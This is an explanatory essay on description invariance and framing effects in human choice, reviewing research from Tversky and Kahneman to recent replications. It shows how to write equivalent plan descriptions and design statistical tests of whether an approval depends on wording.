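# Description invariance as a test of whether human approval carries real information

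## The invariance principle and what an approval is supposed to show

Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Most theories of rational choice assume it, and experiments going back to at least 1981 show that people often violate it. The principle can also be used to test what an approval depends on. If fewer people approve a plan after its description is reworded, and the plan itself hasn't changed, then approval depended partly on the description.

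The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known violation in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes for fighting it, and to treat the estimates of each programme's effects as exact. One group read about lives saved, while a separate group read about deaths.

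| | Lives-saved wording (152 people) | Deaths wording (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% |
| Risky programme | With probability 1/3, 600 people will be saved; with probability 2/3, no people will be saved. Chosen by 28% | With probability 1/3, nobody will die; with probability 2/3, 600 people will die. Chosen by 78% |

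If a programme saves exactly 200 of 600 people, then 400 die, so both wordings describe the same certain programme. The two versions of the risky programme are equivalent for the same reason. Yet support for the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower under the deaths wording. This difference is the wording gap, calculated as the approval rate under one wording minus the approval rate under the other.

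Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that the wording moves the point. Someone who reads about lives saved starts from 600 deaths and counts survivors as gains. Someone who reads about deaths starts from nobody dying and counts each death as a loss. In prospect theory, their model of risky choice, a value function *v* flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions. Saving 200 people is then worth more than a third of saving 600, or *v*(200) > ⅓*v*(600), which favours the certain programme. By the same flattening, 400 deaths weigh more than two-thirds as heavily as 600 deaths, or *v*(−400) < ⅔*v*(−600), which favours the gamble. (The theory also distorts probabilities, but the curvature is enough to produce the reversal.)

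Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, reported that sophisticated respondents were as prone to violating invariance as naive ones, and that the violations persisted when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, cited a then unpublished study in which physicians compared surgery with radiation for certain cancers. Among those who read the chances of surviving each stage, 84% preferred surgery, compared with 50% of those who read the chances of dying.

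### Where the principle comes from

Arrow raised the cancer study with economists because it contradicts something they assume almost without noticing. He used a term from logic, extensionality, for the assumption that a person's choice should depend on the available options and not on how they are described. His example was a consumer whose income doubles at the same moment as every price. The consumer can still afford exactly the same goods, so economists confidently conclude that he or she will buy the same ones, although every number in the description has changed.

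Arrow drew on Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, and they cited his term when they set out the principle at length. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". The paper treats two representations as the same if the decision maker would, on reflection, regard them as describing one problem. They should then lead to one choice, even when the decision maker never stops to reflect. Because the standard of sameness is the chooser's own, a test can show people both versions and ask whether they describe the same problem, though writing two descriptions that meet this standard is harder than making their numbers match.

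Procedure invariance is a separate principle, which says that the method of asking for a preference should not change it. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments in which people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher selling price on the gamble they turned down. Description invariance concerns what people read about the options while the method of asking stays the same.

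### Why Tversky and Kahneman would not give it up

When people violate a principle of rational choice, a theorist can always respond by dropping the principle. By 1986 this had happened repeatedly. Tversky and Kahneman counted four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account on which a rational person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability:

- Cancellation: a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which all the options turn out the same.
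- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.
- Dominance: if one option is better in some state of the world and at least as good in every other, a chooser should take it.
- Invariance: equivalent descriptions should lead to the same preference.

Counterexamples from Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had persuaded several theorists to abandon cancellation. Others had abandoned transitivity, some of them to account for regret. Tversky and Kahneman argued that nobody could abandon invariance and still have a theory of how people ought to choose.

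Part of their reason is that theories of choice build invariance into the definition of an option, and so rarely list it as an axiom. If an option is a set of outcomes with probabilities attached, two descriptions of the same set describe one option, and the theory cannot represent a preference between them. According to Slovic, no one can represent preferences as maximising utility unless those preferences stay stable across equivalent descriptions.

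They also showed that violating invariance can cost people money by their own standards. They asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is $10 better at the same odds, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A theory that let preferences depend on presentation would have to endorse what the 73% chose, and I doubt many of them would want it to.

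Many respondents to the disease problem also accepted the principle. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people both versions and discussed the conflict with them, many still wanted the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that invariance is "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible".

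### Presenter, approver, observer

An approval is a choice between letting a plan go ahead and stopping it. The presenter writes a description of the plan, and the approver reads it and decides. The observer sees the approval and wants to learn something from it. In a hospital, these three might be a surgeon, a patient and an official who audits consent forms. The presenter can also be a computer system, such as an AI agent that asks permission before it acts.

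People who present a choice often care which answer they get. Tversky and Kahneman retell an example from the economist Richard Thaler about a proposal to let shops pass the cost of processing credit cards on to customers. Card industry representatives asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. The prices are the same either way, but people give up a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge.

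Each label is a frame, one of several wordings or presentations of the same plan. A framing effect is a difference in choices that the frame alone causes. Psychologists also use "frame" for a reader's mental picture of the problem. In *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical*, Jullien quotes Kahneman's later regret that using the word both ways blurred "what decision makers do and what is done to them". For testing approvals, the frame has to be the text, because a tester can change the text and an observer can read it.

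The test then rests on a short inference:

1. Two descriptions present the same plan.
2. Only the wording differs between the approvals sought with one description and those sought with the other.
3. The answers differ.
4. So the wording helped to produce the answer.

These steps show at most that the wording helped produce the approval. In the disease problem, 22% chose the certain programme even under the deaths wording, and people's attitudes to risk affected their choices under both wordings. Each wording also went to a separate group, so the results show a difference in approval rates but do not identify which individuals would have switched.

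The inference is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to a walk in the mountains. If the peak that looks taller changes as the path turns, a traveller can conclude that some of those impressions are wrong without knowing the true heights. Similarly, a tester can find that approval depends on wording without knowing whether the plan deserves approval. The test doesn't show which response is right, however. A surveyor can measure the peaks, but Tversky and Kahneman say it is not obvious which of the conflicting preferences in the disease problem a person should abandon. Asking approvers how sure they feel does not help either because, as Kahneman and Tversky point out, being confident in a choice doesn't guarantee making the same choice in another frame. They recommended deliberately framing a problem in more than one way to see whether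 a preference holds up, which is an early form of the test.

### What the observer loses

Observers mostly want an approval as evidence that someone considered the plan and judged it acceptable. They were not present for the judgement and often could not make it themselves, so they rely on the approval. It is good evidence to the extent that the approver would have withheld it if they had judged the plan unacceptable.

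Suppose a health minister announces that 72% of a panel backed the certain programme. If the panel resembles Tversky and Kahneman's students, the minister could have used the deaths wording and announced that 78% backed the gamble. The majority depends partly on the minister's choice of description, so a citizen who hears the result without the wording learns rather little about what the panel thinks of the two programmes, and cannot safely conclude that its members dislike gambling with lives.

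In the 1986 article, Tversky and Kahneman recount a classroom exercise by the economist Thomas Schelling that shows the problem in a judgement about tax policy. A tax table can treat the childless family as the baseline and give families with two children an exemption. Schelling's students rejected a larger exemption for the rich than for the poor. The table can also treat the two-child family as the baseline and charge childless families a premium, and the students favoured a larger premium for the childless rich than for the childless poor. The exemption and the premium are the same difference in tax, so the students opposed making this difference grow with income under one description and favoured it under the other. A presenter could get either answer by choosing the description.

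### Rationality, consent and information

The invariance test is meant only to assess whether an approval is informative. Evidence that an approval followed the wording does not settle whether the approver was irrational or whether the approval counts.

Tversky and Kahneman held that choices ought to satisfy invariance, but they wrote in 1981 that reversals are not necessarily irrational, because looking for alternative frames takes effort and a person may sensibly decline to make it. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, goes further and denies that description invariance is a general norm of rational behaviour. A listener can sometimes have good reason to treat a speaker's choice of words as a clue.

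Whether the approval is valid as consent, meaning that it gives the presenter permission to proceed, is a moral and legal question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes consent as something a person gives to an act "under a certain description", so wording matters. Philosophers disagree about how much. Jason Hanna argued that a tendency to reverse one's choice between certain logically equivalent frames invalidates consent, and Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, replied that the tendency by itself does not. Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, takes a position in between. He argues that if ignorance can invalidate a patient's consent then so can a framing effect, but that removing the effect solves the problem.

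An observer can leave that dispute unsettled, because whether consent is valid is a separate question from how much it reveals about the person's judgment. A child who accepts the same operation under every wording has given steady evidence of what he or she wants, but may still lack the capacity that informed consent requires. An adult might sign for surgery after reading survival figures, but would have chosen radiation after reading the matching death figures. If Gelinas is right, that tendency alone does not void the consent, and the surgeon may be entitled to operate. The signature is still weaker evidence than it appears to be that the patient judged surgery to be the better treatment.

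## Writing two descriptions of the same plan

An invariance test assumes that both descriptions present the same plan. If they don't, someone who approves one and rejects the other may have answered two different questions. Whoever writes the descriptions therefore needs a standard for judging whether they present the same plan.

Two descriptions are logically equivalent when each must be true if the other is. "The clinic opens on exactly four days a week" and "The clinic stays closed on exactly three days a week" meet this standard because a week has seven days. A second standard is equivalence as the approver understands the words, which requires the approver, reading each description on its own, to take both as presenting the same plan. Without the word "exactly", the pair could fail this standard, because a patient asked to approve the plan might read the first sentence as a promise of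 at least four days. A third standard is equivalence as the approver would judge it on reflection. The pair would meet this standard if the same patient compared the two sentences side by side and concluded that they describe the same timetable.

Tversky and Kahneman chose reflection as the standard. Kahneman later explained that in this test the decision maker considers both problems and then decides whether they differ enough to justify different choices.

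### Fisher's refined principle

In *Description invariance*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2023) asks when a changed answer violates the principle. She begins with an agent who knows everything and revises the principle until it fits people who don't.

1. A perfectly rational, all-knowing agent evaluates a thing in the same way under every description. Such an agent cannot rate Cicero's oratory above Tully's, because it knows that Cicero and Tully are the same man.
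2. People evaluate a thing in the same way under every description unless they don't know that the descriptions share an object. Fisher imagines a student who admires Cicero's Catiline Orations, thinks little of Tully's legal defences, and has never learnt that both names belong to one Roman. He rates Cicero higher because he lacks a fact, and his judgements are perfectly coherent.
3. Not knowing is an excuse only if the person thinks the descriptions might refer to different things, whose differences would justify different evaluations. A customer tries on several dresses, the last of which is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. Her personal shopper then asks her to rate the fit of "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". If she rates the fit higher on hearing the brand, her ignorance does not excuse her. She has worn the dress, and the name adds nothing to what she knows about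 how it fits.
4. What matters is whether the person knows that the descriptions, as he or she interprets them at the time, share an object. A basketball player who makes 40% of his shots misses 60%, and people rate him higher when they read about the shots he made. Suppose a reader takes each figure as a minimum. "Made 40%" then leaves room for a better player and "missed 60%" leaves room for a worse one, so the reader has a reason to rate them differently.
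5. People may also evaluate a thing differently if they don't know that its context is the same under both descriptions, and a difference in context would matter. Even with exact figures, a speaker who mentions the shots a player made may be hinting that he shoots better than most (an instance of information leakage). Philosophers could argue over whether a player's standing relative to others is part of his performance or only its context. Fisher words the principle so that it works either way.

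The fourth version brings her into conflict with the reflection test. Someone who took 40% as a minimum might see both descriptions together, realise that they describe the same performance, and withdraw the different ratings. Fisher cites several studies in which people typically judged the two wordings alike once they had considered both. By Tversky and Kahneman's standard, the earlier ratings count as a mistake.

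Fisher rejects this conclusion, at least until there is evidence that the test works. Comparing two descriptions is a different task from reading one and judging a player, and it may change how people read the words. When people see 40% and 60% side by side, the natural way to make sense of the pair is to read both numbers as exact, but people who see only "made 40%" have no such prompt. People comparing the descriptions might not notice that their reading had shifted, because they may have little access to how they interpret a sentence. Fisher concedes that her proposal is speculative and needs testing.

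Fisher wants to know whether people are irrational, and her defence of the approver is little help to observers who want to know what they can learn about the plan from an approval. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" may be choosing sensibly, but if exactly 200 will survive, they have approved a different programme from the one on offer.

### How people read the disease problem

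Psychologists have looked for such readings mainly in the disease problem. The description of its certain programme mentions only the 200 people who survive under one wording and only the 400 who die under the other, while the description of the risky programme covers all 600 whatever the outcome. The psychologist Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect vanished when he completed the description of the certain programme to give the fate of all 600 people under both wordings. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reviews this experiment and several others. When Kühberger described the certain programme only by what would not happen ("400 people will not be saved", or "200 people will not die"), the effect reversed.

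Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that completing the description changes how people read the numbers. The usual argument that the two descriptions are equivalent is what he calls a "proof by arithmetic", in which exactly 600 people are at risk and exactly 200 survive, so exactly 400 die. But the programme descriptions don't include the word "exactly", and linguists agree that a bare number can also mean at least, at most or roughly that many.

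In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave people a version of the problem about 600 lives in a war-torn region, then asked how they had understood the number in the certain plan. "At least" was the answer for 64%, "exactly" for 30% and "at most" for 6%. The framing effect appeared only among the "at least" readers. For them the two wordings were not equivalent, because saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400. When Mandel filled in the missing half of the description, "at least" readings fell to 24% and "exactly" rose to 59%. With both plans fully described, the wording had no effect on choices.

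The surrounding story also affects how people read the numbers. In another experiment, Mandel explained that only 200 vaccines would be available. Most people then read "200 saved" as at most 200 (71%) and "400 will die" as at least 400 (64%). Those readings are equivalent, because if at least 400 of the 600 people die, at most 200 survive. In 1996, Jou and colleagues had already found that the framing effect disappeared when they gave people the same explanation.

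If the "at least" reading caused the effect, adding the word "exactly" should remove it. In one of Mandel's experiments, the wording gap in support for the certain programme was 32 percentage points without the word and 16 with it. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, pointed out that he had only about 38 people in each condition, and that chance alone would produce a reduction this large about 29% of the time. They repeated his procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Mandel welcomed the replication and published a reply. In 2016 Chick and colleagues, who also trained people to fill in the missing parts of incomplete descriptions, also found that the effect persisted with precise wording.

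*Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) reports a similar result from 52 German-speaking students, who answered both versions with unrelated language tasks in between. In the second problem, which was closer to an everyday approval, the students imagined running a research department and decided whether to give a project team more money. 92.3% approved when they read that exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had succeeded, compared with 65.4% when they read that exactly 20 of the 50 had been unsuccessful.

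Claus and Walch also question Mandel's figure for how many people read the number as a minimum. Mandel asked about the number immediately after the choice, so people may have picked an interpretation that justified what they had just chosen. When Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question in a 2022 experiment, 79% said they read the number as exact, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among everyone else.

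Still, the "at least" reading is not just an artefact of the question. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, told people that 1,000 displaced civilians were in danger and asked them to estimate how many would survive or die. People expected 554 survivors on average after a forecast that half would probably survive, but their estimates implied 465 after a forecast that half would probably die. About 69% of the estimates fitted an "at least half" reading, and the people who gave them were no less coherent than the others and slightly better with numbers. How people read a quantity evidently depends on the word, the setting and the question, so a tester has good reason to measure it.

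The best evidence on complete descriptions is also the most recent. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found a framing effect even when they described both options completely, but only 97 people took part in that comparison. DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of them in the complete-description conditions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The framing effect appeared again with complete descriptions, at less than half its usual size.

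| Experiment | Wording of the options | Certain option, gain wording | Certain option, loss wording | Wording gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel's experiment | Original | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel's experiment | With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Classes taught by Uri Simonsohn, a colleague of Simmons and Nelson | With "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Claus and Walch | With "exactly" (in German) | 51.9% | 34.6% | 17.3 |
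| DeKay | Usual, incomplete | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| DeKay | Complete | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |

Kühberger and Mandel were therefore right that incomplete descriptions inflate the effect. The missing information accounts for more than half of the effect in DeKay's data. The earlier experiments probably missed the remaining effect because they were small, typically with fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions, although DeKay notes that they also differed in country and procedure.

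Complete descriptions still differ in wording. People read that 400 "will not be saved" in one version and "will die" in the other. Only one of the models DeKay tried could account for the remaining gap, and he had not preregistered that model. In it, people treat "400 people will not be saved" as milder than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" as less good than "no people will die".

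Small words can matter as much as missing numbers. In a further experiment with 101 students, Claus and Walch replaced "exactly" with the German for "up to" or "at most". Both phrases set the same upper limit. With "up to", more students chose the certain option when they read about lives saved than when they read about deaths, and with "at most" this pattern reversed. So a writer who uses "at most" in one description and "up to" in the other has changed more than the frame.

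### A plan to move a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital board has to approve or reject a move to a new records system. Before anyone describes the plan, the tester fixes the facts:

- The hospital will move all 100,000 patient records on one Sunday.
- The move will cost exactly $2.4 million, from a technology budget that now holds $3 million.
- Staff will be unable to open records for exactly 6 of that day's 24 hours.
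- There is a 95% chance that every record arrives complete, and a 5% chance that exactly 2,000 arrive incomplete.
- The hospital can return to the old system during the first 30 days, and cannot afterwards.

The lung cancer treatment statistics that Tversky and Kahneman reproduce are a good model for rewording facts like these. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. In the mortality version, 10, 32 and 66 have died by the same points. Each pair of numbers adds up to 100, so the versions differ only in whether they count the living or the dead.

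A favourable description of the hospital's plan would be:

> On Sunday the hospital will move all 100,000 patient records to a new system. This will leave exactly $600,000 of the $3 million now in the technology budget. Staff will be able to open records for exactly 18 of the day's 24 hours. There is a 95% chance that all the records will arrive complete, and a 5% chance that exactly 98,000 will. The hospital will be able to return to the old system during the first 30 days, but not afterwards.

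An unfavourable description of the same plan would be:

> On Sunday the hospital will move all 100,000 patient records to a new system. The move will use exactly $2.4 million of the $3 million now in the technology budget. Staff will be unable to open records for exactly 6 of that day's 24 hours. There is a 5% chance that exactly 2,000 records will arrive incomplete, and a 95% chance that none will. The hospital will be unable to return to the old system after the first 30 days, but will be able to until then.

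Without the words "but not afterwards", the last sentence of the favourable description would still be true, and many board members would assume that the hospital cannot go back after day 30. But the sentence would no longer rule out going back later, and someone who reads "30 days" as a minimum might expect longer. The description would then be incomplete in the same way as "200 people will be saved".

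A different mistake can occur in the unfavourable description. To shorten the sentence about incomplete records, a writer might put "Each record has a 5% chance of arriving incomplete." The percentage is the same, but each record's risk is now 50 times as high. The original plan has a 5% chance that 2,000 of the 100,000 records will arrive incomplete, so the chance for any one record is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

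### Checking the descriptions

To catch such errors, the tester can list the consequences that a reader could work out from each description without seeing the fact sheet or the other description.

| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Incomplete | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much will the hospital spend? | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| How long will staff be without records? | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
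| How likely is it that every record arrives complete? | 95% | 95% | 95% | Cannot tell |
| How many incomplete records should the board expect on average? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Can the hospital go back on day 10? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the hospital go back on day 40? | No | No | Cannot tell | No |

The favourable and unfavourable descriptions both answer every question on the list correctly, so they are logically equivalent with respect to those questions. The incomplete description fails the question about day 40, and the altered description fails both questions about incomplete records. If fewer board members approved the plan after reading the altered description, the board might only be responding to the extra risk.

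The tester should also check each description phrase by phrase for anything it implies that is not in the fact sheet. If one writer had called the move an "upgrade", the board could have inferred that the new system is better, which none of the facts establishes. The list of questions above would not have caught this.

The omissions that this check catches can affect choices far more than a change of tone. DeKay included conditions in which each option's description gave only its good or only its bad side. In terms of the 600-person problem, some people chose between saving 200 for certain and a gamble described only as a two-thirds chance that nobody would be saved. They took the gamble in 11.3% of choices. Others chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble described only as a one-third chance that nobody would die, and they took the gamble in 82.3% of choices. DeKay also reversed the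 usual effect by swapping which sides each group read about. People then took the gamble in 62.0% of choices under a gain wording and 20.7% under a loss wording.

Tversky and Kahneman observed that invariance would hold if people converted every version of a problem into one standard form (a "canonical representation") before judging it. People do this automatically when they look at a white plate from an angle in dim light and still see it as round and white, but they don't do it spontaneously with choices. The list of consequences is a canonical representation that the tester builds on the approvers' behalf. It shows that the approvers could have derived the same plan from both descriptions, but not that they did.

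To find out, the tester can give each description to a separate group of readers and ask both groups the same questions. If many readers of the favourable wording think the hospital can go back on day 40, and readers of the unfavourable wording know that it can't, the pair needs rewriting even though the descriptions are logically equivalent. Claus's experiment suggests asking people who have not just voted on the plan, since voters may adjust their reading to fit their vote. The tester can also run the reflection test, in which another group sees both descriptions and judges whether any difference between them would justify a different decision. This is useful for finding differences the tester overlooked, but because of Fisher's objection, agreement among people who saw both versions cannot replace the answers of people who saw only one.

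Some readers will still fail to subtract 18 from 24, and the longer the plan, the more of its consequences they will miss. Fisher notes that her principle may be too strict here, because people could violate it without being irrational if they fail to work out everything their beliefs imply. If board members approve the move when they read "18 hours" and reject it when they read "6 hours", their approval depends on which number the presenter printed, whether or not they are irrational.

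## Assigning the wordings and separating their effect from noise

After checking the two descriptions, the tester must decide who reads which. If each approver reads one wording, picked at random, the tester can compare approval rates and calculate the wording gap. If each approver reads both wordings at different times, the tester can also calculate the flip rate, the share of approvers who give the two wordings different answers.

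### One wording for each approver

Suppose the hospital asks 800 staff whether they approve of its records plan. A computer sends the favourable description to 400 of them at random and the unfavourable description to the rest. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design. If 62% of the first group approve and 51% of the second, the wording gap is 11 percentage points.

The assignment has to be random. If the nurses had all read the favourable description and the technicians the unfavourable one, the 11-point difference might only reflect a disagreement between nurses and technicians about the plan. The rest of the questionnaire should also be the same for everyone, including the order of the options. DeKay notes that listing the certain option first can enlarge the framing effect.

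Showing each person only one wording is close to how people ordinarily approve things, since they usually see one description and decide. It also prevents them from trying to match an answer they gave to another wording.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested whether people who think harder are less affected by wording. They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven framing problems and asked half of them to explain their choices. The wording affected the answers to all seven. In the lung cancer problem, for example, 27% chose radiation after reading survival rates and 51% after reading mortality rates. Students who had to give reasons were generally no less affected, and neither were students who said on a questionnaire that they enjoyed effortful thinking. A committee therefore can't assume that making its members write down their reasons will remove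 the effect of wording.

### Both wordings for each approver

A wording gap doesn't show how many people changed their answers. Imagine two hospitals, each of which puts the records plan to 100 people under both wordings:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve under both wordings | 40 | 45 |
| Approve only under the favourable wording | 20 | 15 |
| Approve only under the unfavourable wording | 0 | 15 |
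| Reject under both wordings | 40 | 25 |
| Approval rate, favourable wording | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate, unfavourable wording | 40% | 60% |
| Wording gap | 20 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate | 20% | 30% |

People who approve under both wordings count towards both approval rates, so they cancel out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. The wording gap is the number who approve only under the favourable wording minus the number who approve only under the unfavourable one, divided by the number of people asked. The flip rate is the sum of those two numbers, divided by the same total. Hospital B has no wording gap, but more of its people changed their answers than Hospital A's did.

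Someone might approve only under the unfavourable wording because they trust a description that includes the 6 hours without records more than one that mentions only the 18 hours with them. A tester who gave each person at Hospital B only one wording would find 60% approval under both wordings and miss that some people would have answered differently under the other one.

LeBoeuf and Shafir also had 292 students answer both versions of two problems, with unrelated tasks in between. One problem was a vote between two politicians, and the wordings differed in which politician represented the status quo. (They concede that this changes slightly more than the description.) Thirty-eight percent of the students switched their vote, but only 57% of the switches went in the predicted direction, so they mostly cancelled out and left a gap of about 5 points between the two wordings.

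The other problem was the disease problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir presented the two versions about 50 minutes apart and changed the names of the programmes so that students would be less likely to recognise them. This time 28% of the students switched, 21% in the predicted direction and 7% in the other, for a gap of 14 points. But in the students' first answers alone, 25% of those who read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read about deaths, for a gap of 32 points.

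The 14-point gap is the average of the gaps in first and second answers, so the second answers must have had a gap of about −4 points, or almost no framing effect. Most likely, many students remembered their first choice and stuck to it. Their second answers would then reflect the wording they had read first, making the 28% flip rate too low. When both are calculated from the same answers, the gap between wordings can't exceed the flip rate, yet 28% is below even the 32-point gap in first answers.

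This wish to look consistent can also make some people seem less susceptible to wording than they are. Among students who enjoyed effortful thinking, 79% gave the same answer to both versions of the disease problem, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording had affected both groups' first answers equally. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* also warns that people who see both versions of a framing problem may realise what answer the researcher expects.

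A tester can reduce these problems by leaving more time between the wordings and mixing the plan in with others. When Levin and colleagues separated the versions by a week in a 2002 experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were no more consistent than anyone else. Randomising which wording comes first also helps, because the tester can then analyse the first answers alone as a between-subjects test, unaffected by the second reading.

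### The retest control

Some people change their answers even when the wording stays the same. Hollard, Maafi and Vergnaud measured this in *Consistent inconsistencies* (2015) with 41 people in Paris, who chose between keeping part of a sum of money and gambling for all of it. In one question they had €10 and could either take €4 for certain or gamble on a 40% chance of keeping it all. One version worded the certain option as "keep €4" and the other as "lose €6". Everyone answered 32 such questions, then answered the same 32 again a few minutes later.

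About 30% of the answers changed between the two rounds, although the questions were identical. People chose the gamble 43% of the time under the "keep" wording and 50% under the "lose" wording, a gap of only 7 points. These questions may have been unusually prone to noise, because both options were worth the same on average and people had five seconds to answer. But Hollard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 15% to 30% of answers changed when the questions were repeated.

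People who answered identical questions inconsistently also tended to change their answers when the wording changed, both in the predicted direction and against it. Their inconsistency was almost uncorrelated with their personal wording gap, in which switches in opposite directions cancel out. A high flip rate may therefore come from approvers who are unsure of their answers rather than from the wording.

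To separate the two, the tester can add a retest control:

1. Each approver reads one of the two wordings, chosen at random, and answers.
2. After a fixed interval, a random half of the approvers read the other wording, while the rest read the same wording again.
3. The tester calculates the share of changed answers in each half and subtracts the share after exact repetition from the share after rewording.

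Suppose 25% of answers change after rewording and 15% change after exact repetition. Rewording then adds 10 percentage points to the rate of change. It would be wrong to report that the wording swayed 25% of the approvers, and 10% may also be wrong.

To see why, suppose an approver has a probability *p* of approving under the favourable wording and *q* under the unfavourable one, and that each answer is independent of the last. The probability that the answer changes after rewording is

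*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

After exact repetition, the probability of a change is 2*p*(1 − *p*) under the favourable wording and 2*q*(1 − *q*) under the unfavourable one. If equal numbers repeat each wording, the average is

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)². Across a group, the retest control therefore measures the average *square* of the change in each person's probability of approving. A 10-point increase could mean that the wording completely reverses the answers of 10% of approvers and doesn't affect the rest, or that it changes everyone's probability of approving by about 32 points, because 0.32² is roughly 0.10.

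Squaring also makes small changes hard to detect. If the unfavourable wording lowers everyone's probability of approving from 55% to 45%, the rate of changed answers is only 1 point higher than in the retest control, but the wording gap is 10 points. If the wording instead raises the probability by 30 points for half the approvers and lowers it by 30 points for the other half, the wording gap is zero, but the rate of changed answers is 9 points higher than in the control. A tester with enough resources should report both measures.

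The control has to match the rewording test closely. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024), 155 people chose between the same pairs of gambles four times. About 19% of choices differed between any two repetitions. People were less consistent when the repetitions were further apart, and more consistent after practice or when one gamble was clearly worth more than the other. A tester therefore shouldn't use a noise figure from a test with a different design, or compare a rewording after a week with a repetition after ten minutes.

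Memory can bias the subtraction too. Approvers may recognise identical text more easily than reworded text and repeat their earlier answer. The control then underestimates the noise, and the tester attributes too many changes to the wording. Longer intervals and unrelated plans in between should also help here.

### How many approvers a test needs

Even if the wording has no effect, two random groups will rarely have exactly the same approval rate. The usual approach is to choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the approval rates under the two wordings are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed for each wording is approximately

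*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For approval rates of 55% and 45%, this gives 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 people per wording. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

| Wording gap, with approval rates centred on 50% | Approvers needed per wording |
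|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 95 |
| 30 points | about 40 |

Fewer people are needed when nearly everyone approves. Detecting a difference between approval rates of 95% and 85% takes about 140 people per wording. The retest control in the example above, which compares change rates of 25% and 15%, needs about 250 people in each half.

A 10-point gap is a realistic target for a careful test, since DeKay found one of 9.9 points when he described both options completely. An experiment with 50 people per wording would detect it only about one time in six.

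Small committees are far below these numbers. Suppose a twelve-member board is split at random into two groups of six. Five members approve after reading the favourable description, and one approves after reading the unfavourable one. The gap is 67 percentage points, but if the wording had no effect and the same six people would have approved either way, a random split would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. If the members discuss the plan before voting, the result is even weaker evidence, because their votes are no longer independent.

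One solution is to test the committee on many plans. Twelve members voting on 65 plans, with the wordings assigned at random each time, would produce 780 votes, or 390 per wording. The tester could then estimate how strongly wording affects the committee on average, but not whether it decided any particular vote. The test may need more than 65 plans, since votes by the same person or on the same plan tend to be alike. Alternatively, the tester can recruit a large group of people with training similar to the committee's and give them the plan, assuming that the committee would respond as they do.

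### How large the effects are in people

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For a yes-or-no choice, a *d* of 0.60 corresponds to roughly 64% choosing an option under one wording and 36% under the other.

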